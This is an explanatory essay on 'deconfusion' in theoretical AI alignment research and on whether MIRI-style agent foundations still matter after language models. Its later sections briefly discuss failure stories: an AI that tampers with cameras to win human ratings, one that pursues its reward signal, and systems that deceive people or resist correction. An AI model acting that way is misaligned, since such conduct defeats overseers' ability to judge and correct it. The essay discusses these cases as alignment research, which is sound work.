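# Deconfusion as a justification for theoretical AI alignment research after language models

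## What is deconfusion?

Deconfusion is research that replaces incoherent thinking about a topic with concepts one can reason with, even if they don't lead to an algorithm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, gave the word this sense in a 2018 strategy update. The tag page *Deconfusion* on the forum LessWrong describes a narrow use of the word, for one branch of AI alignment research, and a broad use, for any subject. The dispute over its value concerns the narrow use, and is about whether people who want safe AI should spend their time working out what "agent", "goal" and "optimization" mean when the most capable systems come from training runs rather than from a theory of agents.

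### Alignment, language models and MIRI

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, the machine learning researcher Been Kim (2023) divided the problem into a technical question of how to encode human values in a machine and a normative question about the values themselves. Deconfusion in MIRI's sense mostly serves the technical question, though it begins with the prior question of what it would mean for a machine to have a goal that somebody could set.

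A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first pre-train the network on a vast number of examples, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Language models are pre-trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. They don't write the model's behaviour by hand, and they can produce it without having a theory of it. The model generates text one piece at a time. Each piece takes one forward pass, a single run of the input through the layers, and is then added to the input for the next pass. More recently, developers have trained models to write out intermediate steps,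 called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within three years he had concluded that aligning such a system would be a problem, and the institute turned to that. By MIRI's own account, it worked on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018, and by 2020 its leaders doubted that their research would succeed in time. It now campaigns for a halt to AI development, and MIRI (2025) reported that it still did a small amount of alignment research in-house.

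The mathematics belonged to a field called agent foundations, which studies what agents are and how ideal ones would reason, decide and change themselves. An agent is, roughly, a system that can usefully be described as choosing actions to bring about goals. The standard model of an ideal agent is the expected utility maximizer, which picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. This model assumes that the agent can finish its calculations, and it offers little guidance on whether an agent should trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Much of the field concerns embedded agency, the situation of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such an agent as smaller than that world, made of the same material, and able to reason about and alter itself.

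### The 2018 definition

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described deconfusion as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's example was infinity. At ten, Soares wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. According to Soares, the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty, Soares was no longer confused, despite not being a better mathematician than they were, because Georg Cantor and others had since worked out concepts that a student could simply learn.

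Cantor started from the idea that two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. If we add eight new objects to the counting numbers, we can pair the new objects with 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Nothing is left over, so adding eight doesn't change the size, which answers the first half of the child's question. The second half relies on an invalid step, subtracting infinity from both sides. Removing every number above 8 from the counting numbers leaves eight numbers, while removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many. Both cases take an infinite collection away from one of the same size, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single value.

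People can now tell which questions about infinite sizes have answers, though this work produced no algorithm and improved no measurement. Soares emphasized most that this understanding can be passed on, so a student can learn in the first week what took an earlier researcher a long time to work out.

### Logical induction as a specimen

MIRI's best-known piece of deconfusion is mathematical work on how to assign probabilities to statements that have not been proved or disproved. Mathematicians sometimes call an unproved statement "probably true", and people know roughly what they mean, but ordinary probability theory does not explain it well. The theory assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every logical consequence of what it knows, so every provable statement has probability 1 from the start. Someone who has not calculated a remote digit of π and gives a one-in-ten chance that it is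 a 7 therefore violates the theory's rules, even though the guess is sensible.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language and refines them over time. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), explains the idea through a stock market. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited money from those prices while risking only a limited loss.

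For example, suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for one remote digit after another. A trader can sell a share each time for 20 cents and pay out a dollar on about one share in ten, making an average profit of about 10 cents a share for ever. A reasoner who satisfies the criterion cannot keep offering this trade, so its prices have to settle near 10 cents. For the same reason, it learns other patterns before it can prove them. If a mathematician's conjectures keep turning out true, a logical inductor learns to give the next ones high probability well before it could check them.

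Scott Garrabrant arrived at the method while trying to get a reasoner to spot both logical relations (a program cannot output both 3 and 4) and statistical regularities, like those in the digits. Simple algorithms existed for each task, but MIRI was surprised to find that they did not combine. Someone with only a vague wish for "sensible probabilities about mathematics" would not have known about this difficulty.

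The algorithm is far too slow to use, and MIRI called it "theoretical rather than practical" on the day it came out. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers were not using it and were not supposed to. He was excited because MIRI could now write down one theory of how, in principle, to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, when a few years earlier nobody there could write down any. He added that they were only "a little less confused" than before, which is a modest claim and comes from the people who did the work. From the beginning, people have used the word "deconfusion" both to describe a kind of research and to defend it. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who said that without the idea of deconfusion the institute's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

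### Handles, languages and translations

Soares's definition conveys roughly what deconfusion is but gives little guidance on how to do it. Adam Shimi's *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021) tries to provide that guidance. It describes dissolving a confusion by reducing it to better understood ideas, and adds the condition that this be done "with an application in mind". The application can be a proposed alignment method with an unclear component, a risk argument that people keep misreading, or even curiosity, so the condition is weak. It still helps researchers decide which version of a concept to look for. There may be no single correct definition of "goal", but researchers can look for one that serves a given argument.

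Shimi also lists signs of confusion. Two people argue over a concept and never find where they disagree. Someone's intuitions cover only a small fraction of the cases the concept is supposed to cover. Or a person shifts between two meanings of a word without noticing. This last case is the most deceptive because each thought looks fine by itself.

In Shimi's scheme, successful work on such a confusion produces a handle, a language, or a translation. A *handle* defines the concept firmly enough for people to use and criticize it. Ideally it is a formal definition, but a list of examples or a story can also serve. Shimi's examples include Alex Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking and Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a narrative of how alignment might go wrong. A *language* is a set of concepts for building handles, which researchers need when every definition they attempt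 lacks some basic part. Shimi's example is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which divided the alignment problem in a new way and named the parts. A *translation* links the confusing subject to a field that people already understand. For example, Claude Shannon showed that one can treat electronic circuits as statements in Boolean logic, which let people use logicians' methods to simplify circuits.

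Shimi distinguishes a handle from a language by asking whether one can apply the result directly or must first use it to clarify something else. By that test, logical induction looks more like a language. It settles no question about a particular AI system, and its developers hoped it would help with other problems, such as modeling a person who has not thought through the consequences of a chess move.

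Shimi cautioned that this account had not yet "paid enough rent" to count as a definition of deconfusion, because nobody had shown that it improved the work. Shimi also had proposals on the separate question of whether a clarification can be checked at all. Philosophers have an older literature on that question, notably Rudolf Carnap's work on "explication", which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one.

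### What deconfusion is not

Deconfusion is different from teaching known results, although the infinity example can make the two look alike. A student today can learn about infinity from a textbook, but mathematicians in 1700 couldn't, because no one had yet worked out the concepts. Cantor and those who followed did that deconfusion, and students are now taught the results. People in the alignment field call writing better explanations "distillation", and Shimi counts it as deconfusion only in the rare case where the new explanation improves the concepts themselves.

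Deconfusion is also different from fundamental research. Plenty of fundamental research uses settled concepts. For example, a theorist who proves that a problem needs at least a certain number of steps already knows what a step is. Deconfusion can also be practical. Shimi mentions a cooking class in which the chef laid out a scheme of what different techniques do to food, and says it was still useful years later.

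Within alignment research, Shimi excludes from deconfusion both proposed solutions, such as having AI systems debate one another before a human judge, and most interpretability research, which looks inside trained networks to find out how they work. Such work may begin with some deconfusion to settle what researchers are looking for, but the rest is problem-solving. When a reader asked whether any good alignment research fell outside deconfusion, Shimi conceded that the boundary is not sharp. In a field without agreed concepts, nearly every project has to do a little clarifying first.

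### A worked example: is a language model an optimizer?

"Optimization" is a good word to practise deconfusion on, because the people who called for deconfusion had trouble with it themselves. In a comment under Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a link post for Soares's update, John Maxwell pointed out that MIRI used the word in two ways. Sometimes it meant finding the maximum or minimum of a mathematical function, as machine learning researchers mean it, and sometimes it meant an agent pushing its surroundings towards what it prefers. Maxwell thought the two had little in common beyond the name. Soares had himself written that he could not explain "optimization" without taking care to avoid nonsense.

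When somebody asks whether a language model is an optimizer, it is hard to know what would count as an answer. Training optimizes the weights, but that describes how the model was made. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022) offers a distinction that applies after training, when the system is given a new problem.

*Direct optimization* means searching afresh for each problem. A classic chess program, given a position, follows possible moves and replies some way ahead, compares the outcomes and plays the best move it has found. It needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, and more time buys better moves. *Amortized optimization* means learning in advance to output answers. One trains a network on millions of games until it maps a position straight to a good move, with no looking ahead. The training is expensive and each later move is cheap, so the cost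 spreads over all the moves, as an accountant amortizes the price of a machine. In symbols, following a suggestion by one of the post's readers, a direct optimizer faced with problem *x* computes

$$g(x) = \arg\min_{y \in A} L(x, y),$$

that is, it looks through the available answers *A* for the one with the lowest cost *L*. An amortized optimizer computes

$$g(x) = f_{\hat\phi}(x),$$

where *f* is the network and $\hat\phi$ stands for the weights that gave the smallest average error on the training data. There is a minimization in both cases. The direct optimizer performs it every time someone uses the system, while for the amortized one it happened once, during training.

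Many systems mix direct and amortized optimization. The Go program AlphaGo used trained networks to suggest promising moves and evaluate positions, and used search to choose a move. Another reader gave an example from language models. Given a program that scores answers, the direct method is to generate many answers and keep the best, and the amortized method is to train the model until its first answer tends to score well. Experiments had found that both methods go wrong when pushed too hard against an imperfect scorer, but according to different formulas, which is some reason to think the distinction is more than verbal.

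Millidge took it from the literature on Bayesian inference, where "amortized" was already a technical term. In Shimi's scheme this is a translation, the only kind of product of deconfusion for which Shimi had found no example in alignment.

This distinction splits the original question into two that researchers can investigate separately. The first is whether the network runs a search *within a single forward pass*, generating and scoring candidates between input and output. Researchers have to look at the network's internals to find out. Millidge thought a powerful search was unlikely there, because a pass has a fixed number of steps and can't loop back. But Millidge also cited findings that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input, which might involve a small iterative procedure inside the pass.

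The other question is whether search happens *across many passes*, as the model writes text and then reads it back. Researchers can inspect this text, vary how much of it the model may write, and see whether the answers change. In a footnote, Millidge called chain-of-thought prompting a very basic form of direct optimization. Developers have since routinely trained models to reason this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answers at once gives "sugar cube". A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and settles on the coffee bean. This is a very small search, which the model can carry out even though the network can't loop within a pass.

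A model can thus be an optimizer in one of these senses and not the other, which was impossible to express before the question was divided. Millidge also used the distinction to make a less secure argument that amortized systems are probably safer, because their behaviour stays close to their training data, whereas a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart from anything it did before. One reader replied that almost any behaviour, including dangerous behaviour, can be redescribed as modelling a distribution of data, so calling a system amortized does not guarantee that it is safe. Another doubted that anyone knows what search must look like inside a network, and took language models' skill at imitating goal-seeking people as a sign that something close to search was happening within the forward pass. A third answered that a network might have learned rules of thumb that produce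 goal-directed behaviour without search. The second and third readers still disagreed, but each could now say what finding inside a network would prove the other right.

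## How could clearer concepts make AI safer without yielding an algorithm?

### The argument in steps

MIRI's case for deconfusion begins with a claim about how people might come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. In outline, the argument that Soares made in 2018 runs as follows:

1. People can reach very powerful AI by trial and error, without understanding what they are building.
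2. A system found in this way may pursue something other than what its developers selected it for.
3. The more powerful an optimizer is, the more precisely people have to aim it.
4. Present concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" do not allow that precision.
5. Stating a problem precisely is a large part of solving it ("half the battle", in Soares's words).
6. Researchers should therefore work out the concepts before anyone builds the powerful system.

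Soares's evidence for the first two steps is evolution. Natural selection produced human brains without any model of what it was doing. Those brains pursue things that used to go along with having descendants, which is why people eat ice cream and use birth control. Soares feared that training would likewise produce a system whose internal targets merely correlate with the score its developers trained it on. Language models have since supported step 1, because developers make them without a theory of how they work. For step 2, evolution shows only that such a mismatch can happen, and it is little evidence of how often training will produce one.

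To support step 4, Soares asked what it means for an AI system to be "reasoning about the real world", a question he could not state properly. Some dangers seem to arise only once a system does this. The chess program Deep Blue reasons about a board, and nobody expects it to seize power, however fast its computer is. Reasoning about the real world can't require correct physics, because ancient humans did it without any. If it means having an internal model that represents reality, we need to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts and Deep Blue's model of a chessboard doesn't. Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused, and concluded that he could not yet name this part of the alignment problem.

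The conclusion also assumes that developers can't learn to aim AI by trial and error, the way they learn to build it, and that the concepts will arrive in time and apply to whatever people build. Soares argued for starting early on the grounds that some confusions can be cleared up only after others have been, so extra researchers can't make up for lost years. The same argument is a reason to worry that the work won't be finished in time.

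People also disagree about how much the argument is meant to prove. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the defences of MIRI's agent research by strength. The weakest is that the research has some value for safety, whether or not other research has more. Wei Dai, for example, argued that studying decision theory helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures. The deconfusion case is the much stronger claim that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI while people remain this confused about agency, although a rough theory might be enough to resolve the confusion.

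Two versions of the case demand a precise theory. Let $P(x)$ mean that people can understand and predict satisfactorily how an AI system $x$ will act. A theory for building a safe agent from the ground up needs only

$$\exists x\, P(x),$$

that is, at least one advanced system that people understand. A theory for predicting any agent whatever needs

$$\forall x\, P(x).$$

The difference matters a great deal if advanced AI comes from training. A theory of the first kind could succeed completely, and its owners could still learn nothing from it about a network that another company had trained. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who defended the more demanding version, though John Wentworth, an independent researcher, did.

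### Routes from a concept to a safer system

Clearer concepts could help researchers make AI systems safer in several ways, which depend on different facts.

Stating the problem more clearly could change what people work on. If someone could define "reasoning about the real world", developers would know which systems need special precautions and which, like a chess program, don't. But the definition would add little if confusion isn't the obstacle, for example because developers can already pick out the dangerous systems by rough judgement.

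Concepts can also rule out bad proposals before anyone works on them for years. Soares recalled that in 1998 serious people said an AI smart enough to kill everyone would be smart enough to see that this was wrong. That reply confuses knowing what people value with caring about it. Once the two are distinguished, anyone whose plan relies on intelligence to make an AI good has to supply another premise. This works only if the flaw is visible on paper and the concept bears directly on AI systems. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is sceptical of MIRI's theories, accepted that it was important to clear up another remark of that period, "we could just unplug it", but he complained that MIRI's agent research did not seem to be directly about AI safety in that way.

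Clearer concepts might help experimenters decide what to measure. For example, it became easier to investigate whether a language model is an optimizer once researchers asked separately about single forward passes and about the text a model writes across many passes. For this to make AI safer, the concepts must have observable signs in current systems, and the findings must carry over to more powerful ones.

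Clearer concepts could also help by making understanding easier to pass from one person to another. Soares believed that machine learning scientists began to take AI risk seriously only after its proponents could state their case coherently. By 2018, he wrote, a 14-year-old could skip years of muddled argument by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. But this makes AI safer only if the people who build it read such work and act on it. MIRI gave up much of this benefit for a time when it decided, in the same update, to keep most of its new results private.

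A concept may also lead to an algorithm that nobody could have designed without it, but this route requires more of the theory than any other. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build two or more further levels on top of it, and imprecise if it supports at most one. Their example of a precise theory is economics, to the extent that economists succeeded in deriving inflation and recessions from individual preferences by way of markets. An imprecise theory is more like a useful analogy, whose errors grow when people build on it. Shah argued that MIRI's theories would always be imprecise. If he is right, they could still help someone reject a bad proposal, but they could not support the many steps from theory to algorithm to safe system.

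### The rocket analogy

The best-known defence of deconfusion is a fictional dialogue that Yudkowsky published in 2018, set in a world where engineers have aeroplanes and simple rockets but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso thinks the way to reach the Moon is to point a craft at it and steer as you go. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which studies how fast one would have to fire a cannonball, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, for it to circle the planet for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will get to the Moon by cannon.

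Beth's problem has a short answer in our world. A cannonball fired horizontally falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, whatever its speed. Over a distance of 7.9 kilometres the Earth's surface also curves away by about 4.9 metres. A ball travelling at 7.9 kilometres a second therefore keeps falling without getting any nearer to the ground. More generally, an object moving at speed *v* round a circle of radius *R* accelerates towards the centre at $v^2/R$. Here gravity has to supply that acceleration, *g*, so

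$$v = \sqrt{gR} = \sqrt{9.81\ \text{m/s}^2 \times 6{,}371{,}000\ \text{m}} \approx 7.9\ \text{km/s}.$$

At this speed the ball gets back to the cannon in about 84 minutes.

The calculation leaves out fuel, engines and weather, so it isn't enough to build a rocket. But anyone who can do it understands that gravity bends an object's path all the way along, and that the path depends on where the object starts, how fast it is going and in which direction. They can then define "aimed at the Moon" as having a position and velocity from which the craft's path will meet the Moon where the Moon is going to be. The direction the craft's nose points is a poor guide to this. Alfonso does think of aiming ahead of the Moon, which moves roughly 260,000 kilometres during a three-day flight, but he cannot describe the path in between. When Beth asks for his trajectory, he can say only that it goes from the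 Earth to the Moon, which is too vague for her to find a mistake in.

The pieces of the story correspond to MIRI's research. The cannonball that keeps returning to its starting point stands for "tiling agents", which build successors that share their goals. The missing calculus stands for logical uncertainty, the subject of logical induction. One defender of the dialogue pointed out to critics that it only describes where Yudkowsky thought the field was. We would need separate evidence to know whether AI researchers are really in Beth's position.

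Critics have objected to the comparison on several grounds. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, accepts that orbital theory was necessary but adds that many other problems were at least as hard. Chemists had to find fuels that could lift a rocket without blowing it up, and they did so partly by dangerous tinkering. Engineers needed heat shields for temperatures from about −155 to 1,650 °C. In 1800, someone who wanted to reach the Moon could have said only vaguely that better chemistry and mechanics would help. It would have been a mistake then to dismiss the chemists' work as irrelevant to reaching the Moon, or to stop the theorists. This is a good case for having both kinds of research, but it is weaker as an argument about AI because, as readers complained, it never explains what in AI corresponds to the fuel or the heat shield.

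A reader who otherwise liked the dialogue raised a more damaging objection. Once engineers can calculate a rocket's path, they know to adjust its thrust and direction. Researchers with a complete theory of how an ideal agent reasons would still need a way to give it the right goal, and it isn't obvious which part of the theory they could use to work out what to adjust.

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argued in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that machine learning is unlike rocketry and computer security. Computer security assumes an attacker who is looking for every weakness. Pope saw no comparable attacker during training, which he thought was more like raising a child. Critics also point out that developers can double a model's size or its training data and it will usually still work, while a rocket with fuel tanks twice as large would probably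 explode. Defenders of the rocket analogy reply that it was about where the system goes, not whether it works at all. A rocket can fly well and still miss the Moon because someone doubled one number in the navigation. Defenders also argue that the system produced by training might itself become an attacker.

Much of this disagreement is about whether developers can correct their course. One critic suggested pausing a model's training before it reaches human level, checking what it has learned and adjusting it, which is roughly what Alfonso means by steering. Beth replies in the dialogue that steering fins may stop working once the rocket is high enough, which is true of rockets because air gets thinner with height. The corresponding claim about AI is that a sufficiently capable system will resist or evade correction, and the cannonball calculation is not evidence for or against that claim.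 Even some supporters of agent foundations have looked for a better comparison, and one of them wrote a 2026 version about Newton's "fluxions".

### Interval arithmetic, or assurance without speed

Soares's smaller example, interval arithmetic, is easier to defend. Computers store most numbers only approximately, so a long calculation can pick up errors that nobody notices. In interval arithmetic, the computer stores a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, and each operation must return bounds that are certain to contain the true answer.

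A computer can bound the square root of a number that lies somewhere between 2 and 3 by taking the square roots of 2 and 3, which are 1.41421… and 1.73205…. If it keeps three decimal places and rounds in the ordinary way, it returns [1.414, 1.732], which is wrong because the square root of 3 is slightly more than 1.732. It has to round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, which gives [1.414, 1.733]. Squaring these bounds and again rounding outwards gives [1.999, 3.004], which is a little wider than the original [2, 3] but still contains every possible value of the number.

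Designing this took careful thought about where errors come from. Each operation takes more work, but people use it to be sure that the error is no larger than they assumed. Soares hoped that some deconfusion about alignment would similarly make AI safer without making it more powerful.

One possible bound for an AI system is an upper limit on the amount of optimization inside an optimizer. Soares mentioned as an open problem whether there is a reliable way to set such a limit. Interval arithmetic works because people agree on what an error is and how to measure it. There is no agreed measure of optimization, so researchers have to clarify the concept before they can bound it.

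The "quantilizer", a theoretical design for a cautious agent, shows what a bound of this sort might look like. A utility maximizer takes the highest-scoring action, whereas a quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a stock of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. Suppose that one ordinary action in a million would be catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 1 percent. Even if every catastrophic action scores that highly, they make up at most one in 10,000 of the actions it chooses from. This limit holds whatever "catastrophic" means, provided the stock of ordinary actions is as safe as the designers believe. The limit weakens as the chosen fraction shrinks, and at one in a million it disappears. Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, praised the design because it assumes very little about what a catastrophe is and gives "too much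 optimization" an exact meaning.

Soares admitted that clearer concepts might not be harmless. Probability theory alone can't recognize a cat in a picture, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. A theory of how to aim an optimizer might likewise help people build stronger ones, and it is hard to tell in advance which insights will. This was one of MIRI's reasons for keeping its results private. Wei Dai gave the same worry as a reason for no longer working on decision theory.

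### Dewey's assessment

In 2017, a year before MIRI began using the word "deconfusion", Daniel Dewey published an assessment of its agent research. Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had given MIRI a grant. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research, but had fallen back on a simple one: if nobody has a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason, its designers will make many mistakes, and even a small mistake in a powerful system could be a catastrophe.

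Dewey agreed with much of this. He doubted that MIRI's theories would describe the systems people actually built. MIRI wanted principles that would completely characterize good reasoning, but Dewey could find no case where such a description had helped anyone design an AI system or fix a problem in one. The obvious precedent was AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and favours the simpler ones. No computer can run AIXI. Two leading researchers told Dewey that it inspired their work, but he knew of no practical system that applied it.

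Dewey also counted the lack of interest among AI researchers as evidence, though with some hesitation. MIRI's work on decision theory also had few advocates among philosophers, but he thought it was good philosophy.

Dewey estimated that if researchers did little other alignment work, mature agent research would have about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10 percent because he expected most of the help to come from another approach, training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Even so, he wanted some of the research to continue, since few others would fund it and it might matter more than it seemed to.

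In reply, Soares called Dewey's simple version of the case a decent summary of MIRI's reasons. He explained that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because it expected a better general understanding of reasoning to help with many failures at once, not because it foresaw an accident caused by ignorance of logical uncertainty. Soares compared the danger to a choice that the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs that run past the end have been a source of security holes ever since. He thought AIXI added little because it combined ideas the field already had, and he preferred to cite the usefulness of probability theory in machine learning.

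The example from C shows that an early choice can do lasting damage, but not that MIRI's concepts would have prevented it. Later events mostly support Dewey's doubt that the theories would apply. He wrote that much of his remaining hope for agent research came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from 2017's machine learning. Language models are trained networks, and developers now routinely refine them with human feedback, which resembles the approach he preferred. It is still an open question whether, as he also expected, a lack of basic understanding will first cause failures that people can learn from. He made an exception for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to.

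### Christiano's method, and whether it needs deconfusion

In 2021, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, described a different way of doing theory. He proposes a concrete training method and then looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes the method and starts again. The story doesn't have to be likely, since he wants a method that works however the facts about neural networks turn out.

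His first example is an AI that learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan it expects them to rate highest. This could fail if the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that the video looks excellent whatever really happened. AI assistants could help the raters by pointing out what they have missed, but the planning AI may know things about events off camera, such as which program a computer is running, that the assistants cannot find out.

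Christiano considered searching only for models of the world that a human can understand. As a counterexample, he imagined an AI that simulates everything atom by atom. He then noticed that this scenario contradicts itself, because the AI's own computer is part of the world and can't run a detailed simulation of itself along with everything else. He repaired the counterexample by giving the AI a less detailed model that was still alien to humans, so the objection to the proposal still stood.

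Christiano did not have to begin this process by defining "agent" or "optimization". He knew that "plausible story" was a vague standard, but noted that cryptography had started similarly. Its founders told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. He gave himself a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method for which he could tell no story of failure. He also thought there was about an even chance that no large theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter.

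This challenges MIRI's order of work more than its belief in clear concepts. Rice and Manheim report a similar objection from Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, who argued that machine learning safety research also removes confusion, so agent foundations may not be the best way to do it. Demski tried to reconcile the two approaches by arguing that when researchers propose plans and try to break them, they keep having trouble with the same unclear words, among them "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". Those are the words to deconfuse, and the failed plans show what the definitions need to do. This gives deconfusion a test of relevance that the 2018 argument lacked, because researchers can postpone work on concepts that no plan needs.

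Shimi had cited Alex Turner's work on power-seeking, but Turner objected to the whole procedure in the comments. Suppose developers take a network trained to imitate people and reward it for approaching a diamond. The network might learn to pursue diamonds, or it might learn to pursue the reward signal itself. Turner thought researchers who follow this procedure tend to notice the second possibility, give up on simple reward training and turn to increasingly strange schemes. He wanted them to study which conditions lead to each result by looking inside networks as they train.

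Demski replied that the method allows for this, since someone whose plan rests on a testable assumption can test it. But he admitted to a bias against such evidence. A small network may learn about diamonds before it can model its own training, while a much larger one might contain the beginnings of both ideas from the start. Demski did not see how tests on today's networks could show with high confidence what far more capable ones would do. Turner thought such tests could greatly reduce the uncertainty.

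## Why is the argument still made after language models?

### What language models upset

MIRI planned most of its agent research before anyone knew that the most capable AI would come from training very large networks on text. Critics now say the research rested on three assumptions. The first is that an AI system's way of making decisions is separate from its knowledge, so one could connect the same decision procedure to a different model of the world. The second is that this procedure is short enough for people to understand, however much the system knows. The third is that as systems become more capable, they approach an ideal decision theory that people could write down.

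All of this holds for the expected utility maximizer, which chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s).$$

Here *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the agent takes action *a*, and *U*(*s*) is how much the agent values that outcome. *P* contains all of the agent's knowledge and *U* all of its goals. For each action, the agent multiplies the two for every outcome and adds up the results, then takes the action with the largest total. If developers built a system this way, they could improve its knowledge without changing its goals, or read its goals and correct them.

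Developers don't build a language model from such parts. Training adjusts a single set of weights, which hold both the network's knowledge and whatever determines its answers. A theorist might have built in concepts such as "cause" and "hypothesis", but the network learns them from data and stores them tangled together with everything else. Critics add that models have become harder to understand as they have grown, and show no sign of converging on a short decision theory.

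Few theorists accept the three assumptions as a description of their own work. The assumptions best fit MIRI's earliest plans, as later readers reconstruct them, in which a small team would work out the mathematics of a self-improving reasoner and prove that it kept its original goals. Even under those plans, people would have needed to understand only how the system formed beliefs and made choices, not everything it believed. Yudkowsky seems to have kept some of this hope. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) points to several places where Yudkowsky and others state or imply that people should look for something more intelligible than trained networks. 1a3orn thinks that a better alternative is probably impossible and that deep learning has little to do with why these systems are hard to understand.

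Other theorists say they studied ideal agents mainly because the mathematics of realistic ones didn't exist yet. They say their subject was always real agents, which include people, animals and, to some degree, markets and language models. If so, language models proved a forecast about engineering wrong but didn't answer the question of what an agent is.

Still, the failure of the forecast makes the theory harder to apply. If developers had built AI from separate, readable parts, understanding one good design would have been enough, because they could have used that design. Since they train networks instead, a theory of agents has to help them understand systems that nobody designed around it.

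### Altair: the agents that matter don't exist yet

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, does not think he should be running experiments at all. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes the field as not quite mathematics and not quite science, because it uses almost entirely mathematical methods to understand something in the real world. He says he can't experiment on powerful agents because none exist, and building one to study would be too dangerous. He also doesn't expect to learn much from present models, because they don't display what he is trying to understand.

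Altair also argues that ignorance about AI differs from the ignorance chemists had about matter. Chemists could not have worked out the true theory of matter by thinking, since everyday observations are compatible with many theories. In AI, he says, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what will follow from them. For example, they want to know what fraction of AI systems would come to seek the same useful means, such as resources, whatever their final goals. He thinks the answers follow from what people already know, just as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms.

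Altair cites the theory of computation as a precedent. Alan Turing worked out what a computer can do in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one, and researchers have since developed much of the theory of quantum computing ahead of the machines. Archimedes probably couldn't have done the same, because he lacked the experience to point him to the right concepts. Altair believes today's researchers have enough relevant experience, because they have spent their lives among agents.

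A long reply to the post objects that researchers already have agents to study. Humans are intelligent and sometimes pursue goals, and language models are easy to test repeatedly. If a theory of agency doesn't help explain either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first dangerous AI systems, which may well resemble present models more than an ideal agent. If it does, researchers can check it against them now. The reply adds that researchers can't learn by reasoning alone how far the systems they want to align behave like agents. Even people fit that description well only in some respects.

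The same critic thinks computation was an unusually lucky case. Many ideas that make intuitive sense have never had a neat formal definition, and "agent" could be one of them. Another reader doubted the history, since Turing wrote the 1936 paper to settle a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and practical machines came later. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident in his account of the history.

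In his replies Altair narrowed the claim a good deal. By "experiments" he had meant things like training networks, and he said he was "constantly fretting" about whether his assumptions matched reality. He wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but after a little over three years he didn't have one, and he expected it might take a few more. This answers the charge that he doesn't care about evidence. But he also gives up much of the original defence, because a theory that makes predictions about current systems can be wrong about them. His remaining claim is that the concepts have to come before the tests.

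Another theorist in the discussion offered a prediction that had already been tested. It concerns the "universal distribution", an idealized way of guessing what comes next in any sequence that a computer could produce. The probability of a sequence *x* is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

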